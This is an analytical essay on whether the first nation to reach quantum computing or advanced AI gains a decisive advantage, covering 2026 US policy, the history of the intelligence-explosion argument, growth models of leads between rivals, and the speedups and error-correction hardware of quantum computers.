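# Quantum computing, AI and the race between nations: does the first to arrive gain a decisive advantage?

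## The claim that the first nation to arrive wins

Quantum computing and artificial intelligence (AI) are central to the technological competition between the United States and China. A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of physical systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, and a large one would solve in hours or days certain problems that no ordinary computer could feasibly solve. AI systems already write software and prove mathematical theorems, and the companies that build them hope to automate most intellectual work. Many politicians, officials and analysts believe that the first nation to master either technology will gain knowledge so fast that no other can catch up, and that it will then be able to dominate the rest.

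### The claim as officials make it

On June 22, 2026, President Donald Trump signed two executive orders on quantum technology. One was meant to speed up the protection of government systems against codebreaking. In the other (Federal Register, 2026), he launched a national effort to build a quantum computer large enough to open an "era of quantum-enabled scientific discovery" and to deliver at least one to the Department of Energy. The order's stated policy is to keep a "strategic technical advantage". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ushers in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), warned of adversarial countries that would use quantum technology to undermine American security.

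Journalists usually give 2028 as the date for this computer, as in the Reuters headline *Trump signs orders calling for powerful quantum computer, targeting 2028* (Bogage and Alper, 2026). The order sets no date for the computer. Its only 2028 deadline is September 30, by which the military is to field three quantum sensors. The target comes from officials. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told reporters "We believe this can happen by 2028", according to the German broadcaster DW. A day after the signing, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), in *Energy Department Announces Initiative to Create and Deploy the World's First Scientifically Relevant...*, announced a competition to demonstrate machines in 2028 with logical qubits "in the low hundreds". A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum calculation built from many unreliable ones.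 The department had in mind 150 to 250 of them, according to Washington Technology's *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer* (2026).

According to Semafor's *Quantum EOs leave much to be desired*, the executive orders brought more coordination than money, and quantum companies told its reporters that little had changed for them. Funding followed on October 8, when the Department of War announced about $350 million of work in *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026). Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called dominance in the field "a critical priority", and his office expects quantum-aided chemistry and materials science to yield weapons that are more lethal and cheaper to make.

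The package included a $150 million loan commitment to PsiQuantum, a California company that builds qubits from particles of light. Peter B. Zuckerman, a senior official in the department's lending office, justified the loan in *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan Commitment* (2026) by saying that America must scale up the technology to "deny adversaries a decisive strategic advantage". The loan still had to clear financial, legal and technical checks. The department's own research agency, DARPA, is still running a programme to find out whether any kind of quantum computer can be worth more than it costs by 2033, as Timothy Frudd reported in *The Epoch Times*.

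The fullest official statement of the argument comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The Commission's 2025 annual report asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal of giving the United States a computational advantage in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science by 2030. It warned that first-mover advantage "could yield irreversible strategic consequences". *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (Federici, 2025), a longer paper by the Commission's staff, reprints the recommendation but makes a stronger claim in its summary, that the first to arrive "could lock in irreversible strategic superiority". Consequences can be irreversible without making anyone superior. For example, a government can't undo a rival's reading of its old secrets, but it can change its codes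 and carry on.

The Commission also acknowledged that it was presuming, for the purposes of its recommendation, that China is racing to build a codebreaking machine and is probably hiding its best work. That may well be right, but readers often mistake this planning assumption for a finding. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), in its Annual Threat Assessment, was more cautious about timing. It expects early developers of quantum computers to give their countries "an extraordinary technological advantage", but notes that no country has built a codebreaking machine and that the timeframe is unclear.

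China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, also names quantum technology among the country's strategic priorities, according to *Pentagon announces $350 million initiative for quantum computing*, a UA.News summary of reporting by the *South China Morning Post*. The summary also cites an official Chinese newspaper's report that the Chinese military is developing more than ten experimental quantum tools for cyberwarfare. But in *全球量子计算研究进入关键跨越期* ("Global quantum computing research enters a key period of transition"), written for the state news agency Xinhua, Zhang and Shen (2026) argued that spending alone cannot win an advantage, that the best machines have no practical function yet, and that some goals are beyond any single country. Beijing has an interest in making this argument because it wants foreign restrictions on technology lifted, but the point about practical function is accurate.

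### Qubits, AGI and superintelligence

A qubit, or quantum bit, is the basic unit of a quantum computer. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit's state is a weighted combination of both. Measuring it gives 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the weights. Describing *n* qubits together takes 2ⁿ weights, so a full description of 300 qubits would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

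Much of the talk of "exponential" quantum power starts from the fact that the full description of a set of qubits grows exponentially with their number, and much of it overlooks how little of that description can be read out. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that qubits can encode "exponentially more information than bits". That is true of the description, but measuring *n* qubits gives only *n* ordinary bits. To make use of the larger description, a programmer has to arrange the calculation so that the weights of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. Computer scientists know how to do that for some kinds of problem but not for others, so a machine with twice the qubits does not bring exponentially more knowledge in general.

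Qubits are also fragile, and a slight disturbance from heat or vibration destroys their state. Engineers therefore spread the information of one logical qubit across many physical ones and correct errors as they appear. A machine that does this fast enough to run long calculations is fault-tolerant. By late 2025, according to Federici's survey, IBM had a chip with 1,121 physical qubits and Atom Computing a machine with 1,180, while Quantinuum and Microsoft had together made only 12 logical qubits. The Energy Department's range for 2028 is roughly twelve to twenty times that number of logical qubits, but still well short of what codebreaking would take.

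Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Policy documents often blur the two. The Commission's 2024 definition of AGI, which its staff repeated in *Two Loops* (2026), begins with systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" but then requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. The difference matters to the race because a country with AGI has in effect gained a great many competent workers, while superintelligence might give it abilities that nobody else could match by hiring people.

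### Where the argument came from

The AI version of the claim is older than the quantum version. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a codebreaker during the Second World War, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The essay was about what would become of humanity as a whole, not which country would get there first.

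Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, added the competitive part in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether a single company or government project could get so far ahead during the explosion that nobody could stop it. The answer depends on how long the climb from human-level AI to superintelligence takes and how far behind the runner-up is. If the runner-up is six months behind and the climb takes a week, the leader finishes long before the other starts. If the climb takes thirty years, both are climbing together for nearly all of it, and the six months hardly matter. Bostrom thought that a climb of days would probably leave one project in control, that a climb of decades probably would not, and that anything in between could go either way.

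In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Washington to act on this claim. The essay series *Situational Awareness* described AGI as plausible by 2027, after which automated researchers might make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less. Aschenbrenner argued that even a lead of a year or two could then settle the military balance. But Aschenbrenner also thought security at American AI companies was so weak that China would steal the decisive ideas, so in this account the lead is worth having only if the government locks down the laboratories. In November of that year the Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, as SpaceNews reported.

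The quantum version of the claim developed separately. In 2018 Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act, which authorised more than $1.2 billion for five years of basic research. The same year *Quantum Hegemony?*, by Elsa Kania and John Costello of the Center for a New American Security, warned that Chinese progress could shift the military balance. The worries were about codes, sensors and lost leadership, and none depended on runaway growth. A quantum computer has no clear equivalent of Good's loop because it does not design its successor, though simulating molecules might help engineers make somewhat better qubits. Talk of runaway growth came later, partly through AI. Federici, for instance, predicted that nations which combine quantum technology with AI-driven research "will compound their advantages exponentially".

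### Leadership, first-mover advantage, decisive advantage

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". A government with such an advantage could impose its will on every other state at once, including those with nuclear weapons. The definition concerns what the holder could do, and Bostrom treated whether it would do so as a separate question.

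A first-mover advantage is any benefit that comes from arriving first, and it may be small or short-lived. A country would have one if it could read its rivals' encrypted messages for eighteen months, until they finished changing their encryption. Ordinary leadership is weaker still, since it means only having the best laboratories or the most capable machines at a given moment. A country can hold it for years without gaining any power over its competitors.

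By these definitions, most officials claim less than their tone suggests. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*, Babin described the quantum race to the House science committee in 2025 as a contest for "technological supremacy", a stronger term for leadership. The Intelligence Community wrote of first-mover advantage for both technologies. Federici went further and expected the first country to deploy quantum technology at scale to have a "durable" advantage, because the field requires solving many new problems while other fields refine existing solutions. It is not obvious why new problems should be harder to solve second, since a follower at least knows that a solution exists. Only Zuckerman used Bostrom's phrase, and in a loan announcement it may have meant only a large lead, as in military usage. If Zuckerman meant it in Bostrom's full sense, none of the official documents contains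 an argument for it.

### The argument in five premises

Such an argument would need at least these steps:

1. The technology causes a sudden jump in knowledge.
2. One nation arrives first, by a margin long enough to use.
3. The lead does not leak away through theft, publication, trade or independent discovery.
4. The leading nation can convert its knowledge into military or economic dominance.
5. Rivals cannot prevent it from doing so.

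The conclusion that the first nation gains a decisive advantage follows only if all five hold. Parts of the June order correspond to most of them. Trump asked for a machine that would open a new era of discovery, set up a national effort to build it, ordered more counterintelligence staff to guard the research, and told the military to prepare applications. The order doesn't address what rivals might do if the plan worked.

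If one of the premises fails, a weaker conclusion still holds, and which conclusion depends on which premise fails. Without a sudden jump, the leader has only an ordinary lead, though a country that grew faster than the others for decades might still pull far ahead. If two nations arrive within weeks of each other, both gain the knowledge but neither gains an edge. If the knowledge leaks, the first nation's advantage lasts only for its lead time, the time a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now. Knowledge that does not give a nation power over others can still cure diseases and earn money. If rivals can hit back, the leader may be the strongest country in the world and still be unable to dictate to a nuclear-armed one. Several of these weaker results would be worth a great deal to a government and may be reason enough to fund the research. Whether they justify a race is harder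 to say because it depends on how the other side responds.

The full claim is demanding because all five steps must hold. If each step has an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is roughly 33 percent (0.8⁵). It is about 59 percent if each step has a 90 percent chance, and about 3 percent if each has a 50 percent chance.

Believers in the AI version can reasonably reply to this arithmetic that a large enough jump makes all the later steps easier. If AI compressed decades of research into months, a lead of weeks might be enough, spies would have little time to steal anything still current, and the leader might find weapons or defences that nobody had planned against. On this view, the probabilities after the first should be close to one, and the claim depends almost entirely on the size and speed of the jump. This reasoning is valid, but it helps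 the quantum version much less. The expected jump there is confined to particular kinds of problem and does not make further jumps easier, so each of the other four premises needs its own evidence.

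## What exponential growth does to a lead

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. If two nations grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by the same multiple. People who expect the first nation to get further and further ahead of the rest often give exponential growth as the reason, as Federici did, but the multiple increases only if the growth rate rises or the follower falls further behind in time.

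Let A(t) be the leader's capability at time t, such as the number of calculations a country can run per second or the amount of research its AI systems can do in a month. The follower reaches each level of capability a time τ after the leader, so its capability at time t is A(t − τ). The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of A(t)/A(t − τ).

### Steady growth

If capability doubles every D years, the leader's capability is A(t) = A₀ × 2^(t/D), where A₀ is the starting level. A follower τ years behind has capability A(t − τ), so the leader is 2^(τ/D) times as capable. That ratio depends only on the lag and the doubling time. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of one year, the leader is 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as capable as the follower. Ten years later, both are about a thousand times as capable as before, and the ratio is still 1.41.

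A six-month lead gives a larger advantage when growth is faster. If capability doubles every two months, the follower is three doublings behind, so the leader is eight times as capable. Doubling times this short may be possible in AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a modelling study for the research organisation RAND, draws on estimates that the efficiency of AI software has recently doubled about every six months and might double every one or two months once AI does the research. A laboratory six months behind would then go from half the leader's efficiency to between an eighth and a sixty-fourth. But the ratio between them grows only while the leader has sped up and the follower hasn't. Once both have automated their research, the ratio stays at the level it has reached.

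All this assumes that the two grow at the same rate. If they don't, the one with the shorter doubling time will eventually lead, even if it started later. A follower that has an eighth of the leader's capability but doubles it every six months will catch up in three years with a leader that doubles every year. Anyone who argues that exponential growth will keep the first nation pulling away therefore also has to explain why it would grow faster than the others, for example because it can deny them computer chips.

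When the leader and the follower grow at the same exponential rate, the absolute gap between them widens while the ratio stays constant. Suppose the leader has 100 units of capability, the follower has 71, and both double every year. After five years the leader has 3,200 units and the follower has 2,272, so the gap has grown from 29 units to 928.

Whether the ratio or the absolute gap matters more depends on what the capability is for. When the two sides' resources work directly against each other, as in attacking and defending computer networks, the ratio is the better guide. The absolute gap matters for projects that need a fixed amount of resources. If developing a new material takes 500 units, a leader with 928 to spare can do it and still match the follower everywhere else, but a leader with 29 to spare can't. When the goal is to cross a threshold, such as building a machine just large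 enough to break a particular code, neither number matters much, because the follower crosses it τ later whatever the shape of the curve.

The ratio also depends on the scale used to measure progress, whereas the lag in months does not. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI that improves AI, gives the example of chess programs. Their progress looks roughly linear in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But each fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Researchers have no agreed scale for general intelligence, so calling one AI "ten times smarter" than another has no clear meaning.

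### A single jump

Suppose instead that a discovery multiplies the leader's capability by J all at once, and the follower makes the same discovery a time τ later. The leader is J times ahead until then, and afterward the two are level again. Quantum computing is more like this case than like runaway growth, at least for the problems that suit it, because a quantum computer does not design its successor.

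Suppose a discovery lets the leader work ten times as fast, and the follower makes the same jump six months later. In those six months the leader does five years' worth of work at the old pace, while the follower does six months' worth. This extra work quickly becomes less important, because the follower then also does ten years' worth every year. Five years after the follower's jump, the leader has done 55 years' worth of work since its discovery and the follower 50.5, a difference of 9 percent.

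So the window is valuable mainly if the leader can use it to do something that lasts. It could read a rival's stored messages, which the rival can't make secret again. It could also seize a resource that nobody owns yet. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) raises the possibility that a country with a temporary lead could claim most of the energy in the solar system. Many more ordinary ways of entrenching a lead take too long. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for semiconductor factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres, so a country with a six-month window could design a better factory but not finish building it before its rival caught up.

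However, the jump might also speed up construction or bring the next discovery forward. The second possibility is more important because if each jump shortens the wait for the next, the growth rate itself rises, and a fixed lag no longer gives a fixed ratio.

### Growth that speeds up

Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. The textbook example is hyperbolic growth, in which capability is A(t) = C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is a date. It arises when the percentage growth rate is proportional to capability. For example, if doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the percentage by which they increase their own number each month, that number follows a hyperbola, and the formula reaches infinity at T.

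The follower's capability is C/(T − t + τ), so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + τ/(T − t). With a lag of half a year, this gives:

| Time left until T | Time to the leader's next doubling | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 9 days | 11 |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but the amount the leader gets done in six months changes. Five years before T, the race looks very close, even closer than under steady growth with a one-year doubling time, where the ratio is 1.41. A close race in the early years is therefore weak evidence that it will stay close.

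Forethought applied a hyperbolic growth curve to national economies of different sizes and found that the gaps between them widened, because a smaller economy is further back on the same curve, as if it had started later.

A lead can widen in this way even if the formula never reaches infinity. Ord imagines a capability that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would always be finite, but a rival a fixed time behind would trail by an ever larger multiple. The rising growth rate matters for the race, and predictions of a date when progress becomes infinite add little.

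### What ends the run

No real process reaches infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone working on intelligence explosions thinks otherwise. But a hyperbola can fit the data for a long time before growth departs from it. In the best-known case, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. As Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the growth rate in the best fit was roughly proportional to the population, which makes the curve hyperbolic. The curve reaches infinity on November 13, 2026.

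The date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, told the Austrian press that the model agreed exceptionally well with data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* ("Why the world won't end on November 13, 2026 after all").

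The curve broke because people's behaviour changed. For most of history, more people had more ideas, which raised output and fed more people. Researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, date the end of this loop to around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Worldwide, the growth rate peaked only in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* ("The end of the world will come on November 13, 2026"), a Slovenian article on the forecast. The population did not start to fall behind the curve until about 1993, according to International Business Times' *Another Doomsday?*. Anyone watching only the total would have noticed the change some thirty years late.

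In AI, the most likely limit on growth may be the time it takes to get from one generation to the next. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on computers and design faster ones. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the computers are infinitely fast.

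This only works if the rounds become arbitrarily short. If no round can take less than a month, because someone still has to make the chips or train the model, the computers reach that minimum after five doublings. From then on their speed doubles once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth, and a rival six months behind stays at one sixty-fourth of the leader's speed. If the minimum were six months, the leader would never be more than twice as fast. Ord thinks some minimum is likely, since the loops involved in AI research range from seconds, for rewriting the software around a model, to decades, for replacing the machines that print chips. The quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better and would probably run out of improvements on their own.

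Capability may also reach a ceiling. Training data could run short in fields where few people write things down, a type of chip could reach its limits, or progress could come to depend on physical experiments that better reasoning can't replace. Once the leader slows down near a ceiling, the follower catches up. A six-month lag would then matter little at the start, a great deal in the middle and little again at the end, unless the leader had used the middle period to do something with lasting effects.

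### Ideas get harder to find

Falling research productivity also works against the leader from the beginning. Economists often break growth down into the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or what each researcher contributes. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found research productivity falling sharply in a wide range of industries, products and firms. Their best example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Keeping that growth rate steady took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a little over four doublings of effort in about four decades.

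Exponential growth that looks natural may depend on exponentially growing effort. If effort stops growing, progress continues but the percentage growth rate falls, and a fixed lag in time becomes a shrinking percentage gap in capability. For example, if capability starts from zero and rises by the same amount every year, a follower six months behind has half the leader's capability after one year, 90 percent after five years and over 97 percent after twenty.

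In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge this finding. They followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. They also found that firms still turned patents into growth about as well as before, while the growth that patents don't explain had weakened. The challenge is serious, but patents are an imperfect measure because an average patent today may not contain as much of an idea as one from 1980. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that returns to research in American manufacturing had risen too, but also that rivals were making innovations obsolete faster. If they are right, ideas have become easier to find but harder to profit from for long, which is also bad for a leader.

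Part of the disagreement is about how to measure research productivity. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes a case in which constant research effort raised crop yields by the same absolute amount each year. Bloom and colleagues would call that declining productivity, because the percentage gain shrinks every year. Others would say the researchers were doing as well as ever. In a race, the percentage gain is usually more relevant, because it determines how much advantage a lead of a given number of years gives.

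AI could offset the difficulty by supplying the extra researchers itself. Ord sets out the condition for this using a standard model by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the efficiency of AI software, and the amount of AI labour is proportional to A for a given stock of computers, then the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help, and is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each software improvement adds more research than the next one requires, and growth accelerates. If β is larger, growth slows even though machines do all the work. Small errors in measuring either exponent can therefore turn a forecast of an explosion into one of a slowdown, or the reverse.

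### Is the growth rate rising, and is the lag changing?

A lead keeps widening only if the growth rate rises, the lag lengthens, or both. The growth rate is hard to judge from outside. Ord showed that no finite run of measurements can prove or rule out an explosion, because later growth can always offset earlier growth. A few years of rising rates are still evidence of acceleration, but not of how long it will last.

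The lag may shrink because the follower copies what the leader had to discover, or grow because the leader's advantages help it gain more. Sytsma's model represents both cases with the rate at which a technological gap changes on its own. At −0.14 per year, the gap halves about every five years, so a leader that starts 1.41 times ahead is 1.19 times ahead after five years and 1.09 times ahead after ten. At +0.5 per year, the gap doubles every 1.4 years. Sytsma measures the gap as a logarithm, so each doubling squares the ratio of leader to follower, which goes from 1.41 to 2, 4, 16 and then 256 after five and a half years.

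Sytsma ran thousands of simulations to see which of these tendencies is stronger. Lengthening the leader's head start from three months to two years hardly changed the share of runs in which the two sides converged, which stayed at around 20 percent, but it made the other runs more extreme. Where investment responded quickly, the share in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years rose from 46 to 62 percent. These shares are not real-world probabilities, because they depend on how Sytsma chose the rate. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to +0.50, so the technological gap fed itself by assumption in about five runs out of eight, and those runs produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. The more useful result is that the sign of the feedback mattered more than the length of the head start.

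When the growth rate keeps rising, a follower has to copy advances faster and faster to keep the leader's relative lead from widening. In the hyperbolic case, the leader stays only 1.1 times ahead if the lag is always a tenth of the time left until T. That lag is six months when T is five years away and less than two days when T is eighteen days away.

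## Which kinds of knowledge a quantum computer would speed up

How much a quantum computer would speed up a calculation depends on the problem. It could work out the energies of certain molecules in days, while an exact calculation on an ordinary computer would take longer than the age of the universe. At everyday computing it would be slower than a laptop, because each of its operations takes much longer. The premise of a sudden jump in knowledge therefore has to be tested separately for each kind of problem.

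### How interference produces an answer

Trying all the answers at once, which popular accounts often give as the reason a quantum computer is fast, does not by itself reveal the right one. Suppose a programmer wants to find a 40-bit password. Forty qubits can hold a combination of all 2⁴⁰ possible passwords, about a trillion, and one run of a checking program acts on every one of them. But measuring the qubits then returns only one random password and whether it is correct. The chance that it is correct is one in a trillion, the same as for a blind guess.

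A useful quantum program also needs interference. The weights that describe a qubit can be negative as well as positive, and the probability of an outcome is the square of its weight, so two contributions with opposite signs can cancel. The simplest example goes back to the physicist David Deutsch in 1985. Let f be a long calculation that takes one bit and returns one bit, and suppose someone wants to know only whether f(0) equals f(1). An ordinary ("classical") computer has to run the calculation twice, but a quantum computer can run it once:

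1. The qubit starts at 0. An operation known as a Hadamard gate gives the outcomes 0 and 1 equal weights of 1/√2.
2. The program runs f on this combination and flips the sign of the weight of any input for which f returns 1.
3. A second Hadamard gate mixes the two weights. The new weight of 0 is their sum divided by √2, and the new weight of 1 is their difference divided by √2.
4. If f(0) equals f(1), the signs agree, the difference is zero, and a measurement is certain to return 0. If they differ, the sum is zero and a measurement is certain to return 1.

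The measurement still returns only one bit, which doesn't reveal the value of f(0) or f(1). The program works because the weights cancel in a way that puts the answer to the question into that bit. Doing the same for a larger problem requires some regularity that makes the wrong answers cancel, and for most problems nobody has found one.

### Simulation and factoring

The most promising regularity comes from nature. Molecules and materials obey quantum mechanics, so a quantum computer can imitate them directly. Electrons in a molecule occupy orbitals, and one qubit can represent each orbital, with 1 for occupied and 0 for empty. A quantum computer therefore needs 100 qubits to represent 100 orbitals, while an exact classical description takes 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, about 10³⁰, which is more than all the world's computers could store. Each further orbital doubles the size of the classical description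 but adds only one qubit and a modest number of operations. Physicists call this an exponential speedup.

To find a molecule's energy, the program first prepares a rough guess at the electrons' state. It then applies many small operations that change the qubits as electrical forces would change the electrons. The weights rotate at a rate that depends on the energy, and the program uses a final round of interference to measure that rate.

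The speedup depends on how good the rough guess is. If the true lowest-energy state makes up 1 percent of the guess, the program needs about 100 attempts to find it. For large molecules, that share could shrink exponentially and cancel the speedup. Chemists also rarely need the exact description, because good approximations take much less computation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) examined both points in *Evaluating the evidence for exponential quantum advantage in ground-state quantum chemistry* and concluded that evidence for an exponential advantage across chemistry had yet to appear. The case for a quantum speedup is stronger in simulating how a quantum system changes over time, because classical approximations tend to break down as the simulated time gets longer.

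Factoring large numbers is the other famous case. Shor's algorithm uses interference to find how often a certain sequence of numbers repeats. This reveals the factors, which breaks much of today's encryption. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, list factoring among the proven speedups and simulating quantum systems among the potential ones. "Proven" refers only to the speed of the quantum method, since nobody has proved that a fast classical method for factoring doesn't exist. Factoring can expose other people's secrets, but it teaches a country nothing about nature.

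### Search and optimisation

In 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found a quantum method for searching an unsorted list. With four candidates, each starts with a weight of 1/2. The program flips the sign of the right one, to −1/2, which lowers the average weight to 1/4. It then replaces each weight with twice the average minus that weight. The wrong candidates go to 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0 and the right one goes to 2 × 1/4 + 1/2 = 1, so one check is enough to find it with certainty.

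On a longer list of N candidates, each round adds only about 2/√N to the weight of the right one, so the search takes roughly √N rounds. A classical search takes about N, so the speedup is quadratic. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved in 1997 that no quantum program can do fundamentally better on an unordered list.

Slow quantum steps offset much of the benefit of a quadratic speedup. Suppose a data centre can test 10¹⁵ candidates per second, while a quantum computer, which has to run the whole test on error-corrected qubits, performs 10³ Grover steps per second. Ignoring constant factors, searching N candidates takes the data centre N/10¹⁵ seconds and the quantum computer √N/10³ seconds. These times are equal when N is 10²⁴, at 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The data centre finishes any smaller search first.

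The time to break even is the classical speed divided by the square of the quantum speed, so faster quantum computers would help a lot. A quantum computer would break even after about four months at 10⁴ steps per second, and after 17 minutes at 10⁶. Using more quantum computers helps much less. A hundred of them sharing the list finish only ten times sooner, while a hundred data centres finish a hundred times sooner.

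Much of optimisation, such as planning delivery routes or factory schedules, is a kind of search, and the general quantum methods for it offer the same quadratic gain at best. Good classical programs also exploit the structure of a problem instead of checking every candidate, so a quantum computer would need a larger problem to beat them. Some researchers hope for more from QAOA, a method that adjusts a short quantum program until it tends to return good solutions, but nobody knows how well it will work on large problems. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum, a company that builds quantum computers from electrically charged atoms, ran QAOA with JPMorganChase on 12 logical qubits. A laptop can easily track 12 qubits, since their full description has only 4,096 weights.

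### Machine learning

A quantum speedup for machine learning would affect the race more than any other, because it could help AI improve AI faster. Hope for such a speedup dates largely from 2009, when Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published HHL, a quantum algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. Under the right conditions, HHL is exponentially faster than classical methods, and much of machine learning consists of linear algebra.

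The conditions are hard to meet. Twenty qubits can hold a million numbers as weights, but loading a million ordinary numbers into them generally takes about a million steps, which uses up the time saved. Reading the solution is also a problem, because it is stored as a million weights and each run returns only 20 bits.

Many quantum machine-learning algorithms avoided the first problem by assuming a special data structure that loads the numbers quickly. One of them, which Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published in 2016, recommends products to customers based on what others liked. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm for the same task that removed the exponential gap, though it was still slower than the quantum one. It works because the data structure also lets an ordinary computer draw entries at random, with large entries more likely to come up, and a modest sample is enough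 to work out the main patterns in customers' tastes.

Tang and others then "dequantised" several more algorithms in the same way, mainly those for data with a few dominant patterns. HHL keeps its advantage for some equations without such patterns. Quantum computers also keep an advantage in learning from data from quantum experiments, which doesn't have to be loaded. Neither case looks much like training a language model on huge amounts of text, so there is little reason so far to expect quantum computers to speed up mainstream AI.

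### The hardware in late 2026

All of the large speedups need error correction, which spreads each logical qubit over multiple physical ones. Using more physical qubits lets the logical qubit survive more errors but also creates more places for errors to occur, so it helps only if the physical error rate is below a critical value called the threshold. A code's distance measures how much protection it gives, and codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 can correct one, two and three errors at a time.

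Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested all three on Quantinuum's Helios, which has 98 physical qubits. They stored a logical qubit for 20 rounds of error checking and counted how often it came out wrong:

| Code distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Failed runs | Estimated errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
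| 3 | 13 | 178 of 15,840 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 17 of 21,600 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 3 of 29,000 | 5 |

In their fit to these results, the error rate falls about 12-fold with each step in distance. The drop in the last step alone is closer to eightfold, but with only three failures, the true error rate at distance 7 could easily be half or double the estimate.

On Google's Willow chip, which uses a different code, errors fell only about twofold per step, according to Quantinuum's *Real Time Error Correction at Increased Scale* (2026). Cutting errors another 1,700-fold would take three more steps at 12-fold but eleven at twofold, and each step makes the code larger. Quantinuum estimates that a machine like Helios would need about 30,000 physical qubits for 100 logical ones, against about 900,000 for a competing superconducting design, as Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reported.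 Quantinuum is comparing itself with a rival, but 300 physical qubits per logical one is consistent with the test. The layout that takes 73 qubits at distance 7 would take 253 at distance 13, where errors would fall to about three per billion rounds if the 12-fold factor holds that far. The 30,000-qubit machine would still be 300 times the size of Helios.

The memory test also left out much of what a calculation needs. The team worked out the corrections afterward on ordinary computers, but a long calculation needs them while it is running. The logical operations the team tested were all Clifford gates, a limited set that a classical computer can simulate efficiently. To do more than that, a machine needs something like the T gate, which is harder to protect from errors.

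On December 2, Quantinuum (2026) announced a small calculation that included all the necessary kinds of operation. The machine corrected its measurements quickly enough to use them in choosing its next operation, which it did seven times during the run. In a separate test of the correction system, logical operations still failed at a rate of 0.7 percent per layer, so a program would get through about 140 layers on average before an error. The company plans its first fully fault-tolerant machine for 2029.

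### Counting logical qubits

Headlines about logical qubits are hard to compare because some codes only detect errors, and detection needs far fewer physical qubits than correction. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that Infleqtion, a neutral-atom company, fitted 30 logical qubits into 80 atoms with an error-detecting code. Quantinuum's *Skinny Logic* describes a code that corrects small errors with only two physical qubits per logical one, but it gives much weaker protection than the 73-qubit version in the memory test.

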